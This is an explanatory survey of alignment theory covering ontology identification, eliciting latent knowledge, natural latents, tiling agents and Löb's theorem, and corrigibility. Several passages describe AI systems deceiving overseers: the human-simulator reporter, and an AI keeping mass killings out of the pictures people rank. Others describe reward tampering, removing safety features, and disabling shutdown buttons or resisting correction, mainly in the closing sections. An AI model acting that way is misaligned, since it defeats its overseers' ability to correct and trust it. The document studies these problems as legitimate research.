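Soares, writing for MIRI, concluded that a diamond maximizer needs world models that it can inspect. The agent must be able to find the carbon atoms and bonds in a predicted future and estimate how much diamond there is, even after its model has changed from atoms to protons, neutrons and electrons. One suggestion is to require the agent to state its hypotheses in a readable language, instead of accepting any program as an explanation.

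A network of variables linked by cause and effect is one such language. It can represent any machine with limited memory, so restricting models of the world to this language need not exclude the true one. The goal can then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. However, the lamp, the lens and the diamond all cause such a picture, so someone has to specify which kind of cause is meant. The network might also simulate another program that in turn simulates the world, which would make the network's contents unreadable again.

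A richer language might group similar objects into categories, so that the winning hypothesis would already contain diamond as, say, category 803,844. The designers would not know the number in advance, but they could write a program that finds the category from its structure. It might search for things made of six of one kind of part, six of a second and six of a third, each joined to four similar things at the corners of a tetrahedron. The agent could run this program again whenever its model changed. This would be a good solution if the program always found the right category, but the designers would have to guess how future models will describe protons.

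People seem to use models with several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when choosing an alloy, and knows that the wings are made of atoms without modelling them that way. Soares described human reasoning about the universe as working outwards from the middle. People begin with things such as rocks and other people, later discover that these are made of atoms, and are never certain they have reached the lowest level. A goal defined at a middle level could still apply after discoveries about lower levels. In 2015 Soares wrote that nobody yet understood how to formalize this kind of reasoning, so nobody could have written a program for it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

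Whenever its model changed, the agent could also ask its programmers what they meant. This is sensible for questions like the one about carbon-14, but the agent has to find the programmers first. If its instructions describe them as beings made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, the original problem returns. The programmers may be easier to find than diamonds, because the agent could look for whatever caused its own code to exist. Even if it finds them, they can give good answers only if they understand the situation.

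### The pointers problem

People's own goals also depend on a world model. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are. But there are no ghosts, so it is unclear what a helpful AI should do.

Ghosts are an extreme example of what statisticians call a latent variable, which a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly. People infer trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes. Most of what people value is also inferred, including the happiness of strangers they will never meet. Wentworth asks which features, if any, of the real world or of another agent's world model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. He considers this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

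The difficulty remains even for an idealized person who reasons perfectly and always maximizes expected utility. This person's utility depends on latent variables, so they can only estimate it. Their behaviour depends only on the estimate, so observing it reveals nothing about errors in the estimate. An AI can raise the estimate by misleading the person. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. People give low ranks to the worlds in which they notice pictures of mass graves, and the AI learns to prefer worlds where mass killings stay out of the news.

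The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. This would work if people could calculate every consequence, their models of the world were accurate, and the actions made sense in those models. Unlimited computing power meets only the first condition. A person from before the scientific revolution could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering, however long they had to think.

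An AI therefore has two unsatisfactory models to choose from. The person's model gives the goal a definite meaning but makes some wrong predictions, while the AI's own model predicts well but may not contain the things the person cares about. Wentworth thinks many concepts do refer to something real, such as trees, since anyone who examines one tree can predict a good deal about others. When a concept refers to nothing, what the AI should do probably depends on the person. Someone who learns that ghosts do not exist might stop caring about them, or might decide that they had cared about respect for the dead all along.

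### Eliciting latent knowledge

If an AI's model contains the facts that people care about, the AI could report them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) investigates how to train it to do so. The report, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, describes a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. An AI considers many sequences of actions, a trained predictor forecasts what the camera would show after each one, and people judge which forecasts look good. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

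A predictor that correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show presumably represents the hacking somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra component, the reporter, to use that state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on situations that people understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in those situations. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human concepts. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

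| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with a hacked camera that nobody could detect | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only the first two kinds of case, so training on it does not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes.

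Christiano and colleagues analyze possible remedies as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it could produce a bad reporter. The builder might ask a person to operate the vault in ways that would fool other people and then label what really happened. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful human observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of. If other AI systems teach people more science, the breaker's reporter simulates an observer with that knowledge. This reporter still fails when the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors that even the best human understanding lacks.

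This last objection applies only if computing power is limited. ARC was looking for a method that needs only a little more computation than training the vault's AI without it, and teaching people everything the AI knows might take far more. With unlimited computing power, people and their assistants could learn as much as they liked. They could even search for the change to their own model of the world that would give the best predictions. But the best predictive model might have no variables for diamonds or robbers, in which case people who adopted it couldn't say whether the diamond was safe.

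People could still watch the model at work. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a program that simulates our universe, along with a way to view the result. Discovering the rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years. They think the right match might be obvious to anyone who found it, but they don't have a description of how people would recognize it in whatever model they received. With such a description, a very slow version of the method would be possible, and the remaining difficulty would be mostly computational.

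Another approach is to penalize bad reporters for their internal structure. The direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator, because it needs only a dictionary between two models, while the human simulator needs a whole model of a person. If the dictionary takes half a million bits and the model of a person takes a million, a penalty for length favours the direct translator. But as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, the dictionary may grow to two million bits while the model of a person stays the same size, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

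A penalty for computation time is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The direct translator could still take longer than simulating a person if the training questions are easy for the simulated person and the predictor has, say, 10<sup>13</sup> variables to look through. One could also reward the reporter for answering from an early stage of the predictor's calculation, before the predictor has worked out what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. The reporter can then answer that the diamond is safe as soon as the predictor has calculated that people will *believe* it is safe.

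The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* is to train another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, on the theory that this would be easy if the reporter were a human simulator. But a direct translator also has to represent human concepts, so its activity might help with the predictions too.

### Do different minds use the same concepts?

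All these difficulties would shrink if different minds tended to divide the world up in the same way. Wentworth calls concepts of this kind natural abstractions. He and David Lorell have tried to find out when translation between models is guaranteed to be possible. In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them by different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

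- Mediation: once Λ is known, X<sub>1</sub> provides no further information about X<sub>2</sub>. In symbols, P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- Redundancy: either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> is enough on its own to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Someone can work out the temperature from either of two separate regions of the gas, and once they know it, they learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

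The main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> each contain all the information in it. Bob's variable must contain any information that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> share, so it contains all the information in Alice's. Conversely, Bob might use X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his latent variable, since both satisfy mediation trivially. For Alice to be certain, her variable must therefore be computable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

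The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always guess what she noted, with an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so by the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, about what she noted.

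Diamond is probably a good candidate for a natural latent. Two distant parts of a crystal have the same lattice, and someone who knows the lattice and the temperature learns little about the vibrations in one part from those in the other. If diamond is a natural latent, any model that fully explains how the two parts are related contains the information that they are diamond, whether the model describes atoms or quantum fields. This is a substantial reply to the worry that the model might not contain that information, but it doesn't show the designers where to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

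The theorem also starts from observables that both agents share. For a machine with a camera, the observables are bits on a wire, so the two parts of the crystal are themselves latent. A natural latent of the camera's signal might describe what is on a screen.

#### Models that nearly agree

The two agents must also make the same predictions, and near agreement is not always enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a communication channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input exactly, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2<sup>−50</sup>. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, and Bob's is empty. Both latents satisfy the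 conditions with an error below a billionth of a bit.

One reader asked whether this was undesirable, since a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. Another doubted that two agents with similar experience would ever differ in this way. Both points are reasonable, but an ontological crisis may be a case where they would. A diamond maximizer that gives quantum mechanics a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup> needs only about 50 bits of evidence to take it seriously, and its natural latents might change completely when it does. The post offers a partial repair by constructing the latents so that similar predictions lead to similar latents, but this guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows.

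Another gap concerned latents that neither observation determines exactly. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom explains both whether the mirror is foggy and whether the person in it has goose pimples. The two signs are about equally informative, but neither reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that, in all such cases, there is also a coarser variable that either sign nearly determines, such as whether the room is cold enough for the mirror to fog. They published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025. Alfred and Jeremy set out to improve the proof and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of work, which they described in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). A new proof followed in August 2026. The flaw did not affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, which assumes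 the stricter condition.

#### Concepts in trained networks

Whether real learners share concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word could refer to. They also cite evidence that neural networks contain structures people can interpret, and that different networks develop similar internal representations.

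An early study, *Asking without Telling* (2020), looked for categories in the language models BERT and ELMo. The researchers trained a simple classifier to answer a yes-or-no question from the models' internal representations, but made it first sort the examples into subclasses of its own. Some of the subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as a distinction between large and small numbers, did not match the standard categories of linguistics.

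A concept found in a network may still be unusable as a goal. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that split a language model's internal activity into separate features. The researchers generated sentences from artificial grammars so they knew which concepts each sentence contained. They then made pairs of concepts occur together increasingly often to see whether the methods would recover the concepts or just the correlation between them. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Altering a single feature to change one concept often changed several other concepts too, even in these idealized conditions.

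A feature that is active whenever diamonds are present may still be the wrong thing to maximize, which is a problem for a designer who wants to connect a utility function to a network's feature for diamond. Some researchers also doubt that human concepts cover everything a network represents. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing languages lack words for machine concepts and proposes inventing new ones.

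None of this evidence comes from machines with unlimited computing power, so it may not apply to them. Wentworth and Lorell expect many learners to use natural latents partly because a natural latent is the smallest summary that connects one part of the world to another, which is useful to a system that can pass on only a limited amount of information. A machine that can follow every particle doesn't need summaries, so it might predict a jeweller's shop perfectly without a category for diamond. This suggests that AIXI's unreadable programs make ontology identification look harder than it would be for a system that has to summarize, and designers could build such a system even on an unlimited computer.

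Much about how concepts work is still unexplained. In *The Plan*, a review of his research programme, John Wentworth (2025) wrote that natural latents show what information a model has to pass around, but show much less about how to represent it or which laws connect the high-level variables. He described how networks represent the structure of their surroundings as a wide-open question.

A commenter on John Wentworth's review objected that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that uses them. Love and humour may be natural for people and much less so for an AI. The concept of a chair may similarly depend on the human body, because rocking chairs, bar stools and aircraft seats have little in common except that people can sit on them. An AI could still learn all these concepts by studying people. But the theorem guarantees a translation only for natural latents, and a concept that depends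 on human bodies or emotions is natural, if at all, only in parts of the world that people have shaped. There is therefore more reason to hope that minds share a concept of diamond than that they share concepts of most things people value.

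## Keeping goals through self-modification

Suppose a diamond maximizer can reliably find diamond in its world model. It might still rewrite its own code, or build a more capable machine to do the work, and the new program might pursue something else. Researchers usually treat these as one problem, because in both cases the agent must decide whether to hand control to a new program. It should do so only if the new program will pursue the same goal at least as well. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties "tile", like a pattern repeated across a floor, if the agent has no motive to change them over time.

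### When the agent can predict its successor

An agent that is larger than its successor can check it by exact simulation, even if the successor runs forever. If the successor and its surroundings follow fixed rules and have B bits of memory in total, they can be in at most 2<sup>B</sup> states, so they must start repeating within 2<sup>B</sup> steps. Simulating them takes B bits and counting the steps takes about B more, so an agent with a little over 2B spare bits could work out the successor's entire future.

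But successors checked in this way keep getting smaller. If each generation has half the memory of the one before, a line that starts with a trillion bits has fewer than a thousand after 30 generations.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked whether an ideal agent would want to change its goals at all. In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also selects the policy or utility function that it will use in the next turn. They compared three kinds of agent:

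| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present or its future policy | Encourages it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Makes no difference |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will have by then | Discourages harmful changes |

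The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 each turn. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each turn counts for 90% as much as the one before, honest play earns an average of 0.6 a turn, and an agent with no interest in chess would earn 0.1. Honest play is then worth 6 in total.

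The hedonistic agent expects the new utility function to give it 1 in every turn, for a total of 10, so it types the command. The realistic agent calculates that its altered self would play badly and earn a total of only 1 by its current utility function, so it does not type the command. The ignorant agent assumes it will play just as well after the change, so it expects 6 either way and might type the command by accident.

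The theorem about realistic agents shows that if an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not alter its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that this result holds even for ignorant agents, since a rule against pointless changes is enough to stop them. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

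The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows exactly what each modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe next can depend on its outward actions and observations, but not on its modifications. The theorem covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy might behave badly in situations that should never arise.

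A realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program that sends its rewards, because this leaves its utility function unchanged. It may also remove features that its designers included to make it explore unfamiliar options or keep learning what people value, because those features lower its expected utility. For the same reason, it will resist operators who try to correct a badly chosen goal.

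Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". To evaluate a modification, such an agent has to work out what its modified self would do in every situation it might meet. The theorem therefore establishes which utility function an agent should use to judge a successor, but it assumes that the agent can predict what the successor will do.

### Successors that the agent cannot predict

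An agent cannot predict every action of a smarter successor, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. In a 2015 MIRI report, Benja Fallenstein and Soares call reliable reasoning about such successors "Vingean reflection". They argue that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not capture the principle.

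People reason this way about one another. Someone who hires a grandmaster to play a club champion can expect a win without knowing any of the moves in advance. But this reasoning is harder to make exact when the successor has a lot of freedom. Soares and Fallenstein point out that engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an AI general that runs an entire war and invents its own strategies would be a very different problem.

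*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that always finishes can approve every good successor and reject the rest, even with a very simple measure of quality. In the proof, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current agent scores 0, so a good successor is one that scores 1. For any proposed test, one can construct a candidate that contains a copy of the test and runs it on the candidate's own code. The candidate outputs 0 if the test approves it and 1 if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way.

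Randomness does not help if the test must still be right at least two-thirds of the time for every candidate. The problem remains even if the program receives a source of proposals and only has to return one improvement whenever there is one. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are classical and that the basic result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general method for deciding what programs compute.

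The guarantees hold again when the test measures performance over a fixed number of steps and has a finite list of candidates, because it can run them all. A candidate can no longer defeat the test by running a copy of it, since the test takes longer than the time it allows each candidate. This is again exact simulation by a tester larger than what it tests. The test can still fail, as Moser and colleagues demonstrate with a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score but lowers the true one.

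A similar problem arises when one system supervises another. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower of supervisors, each able to run any program and to modify itself. Under the paper's assumptions, no general method can determine whether a supervisor's verdicts will remain correct after its next modification. One can check again after the modification, but the new version will already be acting.

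As with the halting problem, an agent can avoid these limits by building only programs that it can check. It needs a way to recognize *some* successors that are both safe and as capable as itself.

### Löb's theorem

An agent could approve only successors it can prove to be good. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein consider formal logic a natural place to start because people already use it when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

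Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied self-modifying agents in a draft that Yudkowsky announced in June 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals. The most straightforward design failed because of a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Let T be a formal proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the statement "T has a proof of φ". The notation T ⊢ φ means that T does prove φ. Löb's theorem is:

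If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ itself. This is surprising because anyone who relies on T presumably thinks that everything it proves is true, yet T cannot prove this in general. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

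The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. It also relies on T being able to prove simple facts about its own proofs, such as that a proof of X and a proof of "if X, then Y" can be combined into a proof of Y.

1. Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent, in T, to "if ψ has a proof in T, then φ is true", or □ψ → φ.
2. Suppose that ψ has a proof. Then T also proves □ψ → φ, because this is equivalent to ψ. T can check the proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
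3. By assumption, T ⊢ (□φ → φ). Combining this with the previous step gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ. It can check that proof, so T ⊢ □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent's goal, G, is that the world will contain at least a tonne of diamond by a certain date. The agent takes an action only if the system T proves that the action leads to G. It is considering building a successor with the same goal, system and rule. Let b be the statement that the successor takes some particular action, such as starting a furnace.

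1. To approve the successor, the agent needs T to prove b → G for every action that the successor might take.
2. The agent can read the successor's code, so T can prove that the successor starts the furnace only if T proves that this leads to G. In symbols, T ⊢ (b → □(b → G)).
3. The agent now knows that if the successor starts the furnace, b → G has a proof. To conclude that G will come about, it needs T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G), which means that if T proves the furnace will work, it will.
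4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can already prove b → G.

The agent can therefore approve the successor only by checking each possible action itself. It cannot use the general argument that the successor will act only on proofs and that proofs are reliable. Soares and Fallenstein describe how one would like the agent to reason: the successor reasons much as the agent does, the agent's reasoning is sound, and so the successor's must be too. A consistent system of this kind cannot support that argument.

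Adding the missing statement to T as an axiom for every action doesn't solve the problem if the successor also uses the enlarged system. Both agents then need a proof that the enlarged system is reliable, and Löb's theorem applies to that system too. If a system proved its own reliability for every action, it would also prove that every action leads to G, including smashing the furnace, so the agent's rule would permit any action.

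### Successors with weaker proof systems

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, and let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus every statement of the form "if T<sub>0</sub> proves φ, then φ is true". T<sub>2</sub> is built from T<sub>1</sub> in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>5</sub> can complete the argument about the furnace for a successor that uses T<sub>4</sub>, because T<sub>5</sub> contains the missing statement about T<sub>4</sub>. That successor can approve one that uses T<sub>3</sub>. The fifth successor uses T<sub>0</sub> and cannot approve any successor of the same kind.

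Starting from an infinite level does not prevent this. An agent whose system contains T<sub>n</sub> for every whole number n could choose a successor at any level, even level 10<sup>100</sup>, but the countdown would begin from there. That many approvals would probably be enough in practice. The bigger and stranger problem is that every supposed improvement must have a weaker logic than its parent. Even a successor that is faster and has better sensors will be unable to prove some things that its parent can.

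### Probabilities in place of proofs

Real agents would rely mostly on probabilities, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If its probability for φ lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. In symbols, whenever a < P(φ) < b,

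P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

This lets the agent know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. Consider a sentence L that is equivalent to "the agent's probability for L is less than one half". If that probability were 0.4, the agent would be certain that it was less than one half, and therefore certain of L, which would make the probability 1. If the probability were 0.6, the agent would be certain that L was false, which would make the probability 0. The only consistent value is exactly one half. The agent is then certain that the value is between 0.499 and 0.501, but cannot tell whether the value is less than one half.

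The small remaining uncertainty avoids the contradiction, but no finite computer could calculate such a complete assignment of probabilities. Tolerating small errors over many generations would also be risky. If each approval independently has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, the chance that 1,000 approvals in a row are correct is about 37%.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much probabilities help. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that many of the logical obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic self-reference as a partial way around the obstacle, and accepts only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Armstrong's observation removes one proof that self-trust is impossible, but it does not show how to build an agent whose self-trust is justified.

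Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, goes further because a finite computer can run it. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities over time. Before calculating the millionth digit of π, for example, a reasoner might give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no trader with a reasonably simple and fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If an agent kept making the same avoidable mistake, some trader could exploit it in this way, so the agent must eventually stop making such mistakes. In the long run, the agent also learns to trust its own later probabilities, with small margins of error.

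This is close to the kind of trust that one proof-based agent cannot have in another, but the guarantee applies only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to decide today whether to hand over control. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at a time, and a full description of its own beliefs is far too long to be one of them. A June 2018 post listed on LessWrong's page about *tiling agents* is titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

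### A tiling theorem without proofs

Demski and colleagues proved several theorems about agents that maximize expected utility. They start from the fact that some seemingly rational agents want to modify themselves even when their goals never change.

In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. After heads, paying only loses money, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so an ordinary agent would rewrite itself in advance to pay. This does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes that what an agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption fails here because the predictor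 responds to what the agent *would* do.

Updateless decision theory, which Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in, so it pays the $10 without modifying itself. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses the agent's responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues proved that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself in a "fair" world, where results depend only on outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it, so the two are worth the same. The proof is short, but it applies to an agent that chooses all its responses in advance and so never has to trust its later choices.

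In UDT 1.0, the agent makes each choice separately. This is closer to the original problem, but the choices may not fit together. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and won't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green only $2, so it may press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. It would then have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

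The most interesting theorem shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself under these assumptions:

- Each modification changes the agent's response to just one observation and cannot force further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as having the agent choose it.
- The agent knows that its other choices will follow its own decision rule, though it may not know what they will be.
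- It is certain that its separate choices fit together, which rules out cases like the buttons.
- Its estimate of how well the best later choice will turn out is at least as high as it would be if it had already worked out what that choice was.

The agent reasons about its later choices without predicting them, so the theorem formally satisfies the Vingean principle. But Demski and colleagues admit that the last assumption almost violates the principle, and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. They also describe their results as mathematical sketches. The theorem is evidence that the problem is easier than it seemed from work on proof-based agents, but no one has yet turned it into a program that satisfies all the assumptions.

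### Would an unlimited agent need a successor?

This problem may disappear when computing power is unlimited. Agents usually improve themselves to become faster or to search further ahead, and a machine that can already search every plan would gain nothing from either. It could also use UDT 1.1, which chooses every response in one enormous calculation. Demski and colleagues reject UDT 1.1 as unrealistic because a real agent cannot do this, but an agent with unlimited computing power can. If the agent starts out knowing its possible observations and the world is fair, it can decide all its future behavior at the start and does not need to trust anyone.

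An agent with unlimited computing power might still want help. A diamond maximizer spread over many star systems could not direct every furnace from one place, because its signals would take years to arrive. It might therefore build other agents with computers as large as its own. An agent that reconsiders its decisions each day also has to rely on tomorrow's version of itself, which is exactly as powerful as today's. And if the agent is part of the world it models, as *Embedded Agency* requires, it cannot assume that its hardware will keep running the same program.

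Faster computers do not remove the logical obstacle in any of these cases, because what T can prove does not depend on how long the proof takes to find. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), following work by Andrew Critch, states a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can consider only proofs up to a certain length. Let □<sub>k</sub> mean "has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a statement about the number k. If T proves that □<sub>k</sub>φ[k] → φ[k] for all k above some threshold, then for every large enough k, T proves φ[k] in at most k symbols. Raising the limit on proof length therefore does not give an agent a general reason to trust others with the same limit.

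The same theorem can help agents cooperate. The paper describes a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. By the bounded theorem, if k is large enough, two copies of the program both find a proof and cooperate, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's.

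A large enough parent can get around the obstacle. If a successor considers only proofs of up to a million symbols, the parent can list every such proof and check what the successor might conclude from it. A parent with a halting oracle could judge any ordinary program by Moser and colleagues' measure, but a candidate with the same oracle could contain a copy of the parent's test and defeat it. Each result depends on how powerful the parent is compared with its successor, so making both programs more powerful does not help.

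Whether the problem remains with unlimited computing power therefore depends on who has the power. A single agent larger than anything it builds can simulate what it builds. For agents of equal power, there are promising theorems but no complete program known to work. People who build an AI more capable than themselves are worse off than either, because they are the smaller party from the start. Demski and colleagues suggest that tiling theorems might eventually help with this case too, by showing when people would have no reason to wish they had built the AI differently.

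## Accepting correction and shutdown

An agent that reliably keeps its goal will also keep a mistaken one. Programmers who are unsure they stated the goal correctly will want the option to change it later, or at least to switch the agent off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists such corrections. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage, and it builds only agents that are also corrigible.

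Corrigibility would make it less urgent to state human values correctly on the first attempt, because people could fix the mistakes they noticed. But it has proved hard to write a program for a corrigible agent, even if the program could run on a computer of unlimited size.

### Why a fixed goal gives an agent a reason to resist

Suppose the programmers of a diamond maximizer accidentally give it a definition of diamond that includes cubic zirconia, an imitation. By that definition, the agent expects to make 100 tonnes of diamond if they leave it alone and 5 tonnes if they correct the definition. It compares the two futures using its current utility function, so it ranks the correction 95 tonnes lower. The agent may understand that its programmers meant something else, but this only helps it predict what they will do and does not change what it maximizes.

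Soares and colleagues study shutdown as a simplified model of correction in general. Simple programs are easy to shut down. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that has no information about being switched off and could not prevent it. A more capable agent could plan to disable its shutdown button, persuade its programmers not to press it, or build helpers that have no button.

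More computing power can make an agent resist a shutdown it would otherwise have allowed, even if its goal stays the same, because better planning can find ways to resist that sacrifice less of the goal. Suppose the diamond maximizer would make 100 tonnes if left running, but there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it has made any. If it does nothing about this, it expects to make 70 tonnes. A weak planner might find only one way to disable the shutdown button, which would reduce its output by 50 tonnes, so it would do better to leave the button alone. A machine that searches every plan might find a way that loses only 1 tonne, leaving 99, so it would disable the button.

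Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button would still leave it with a reason to resist. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The agent, they argue, would search for ways to influence its programmers that their definition of deception does not cover. On an unlimited computer, that search would be exhaustive, and the agent would find any gap in the definition.

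It is less clear how many goals would lead to resistance. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) takes a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation, then swaps the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. After the swap, an agent that cares enough about the future prefers to keep running. Each such state gives a different swap, so if there are many such states, more reward functions favour running than shutdown.

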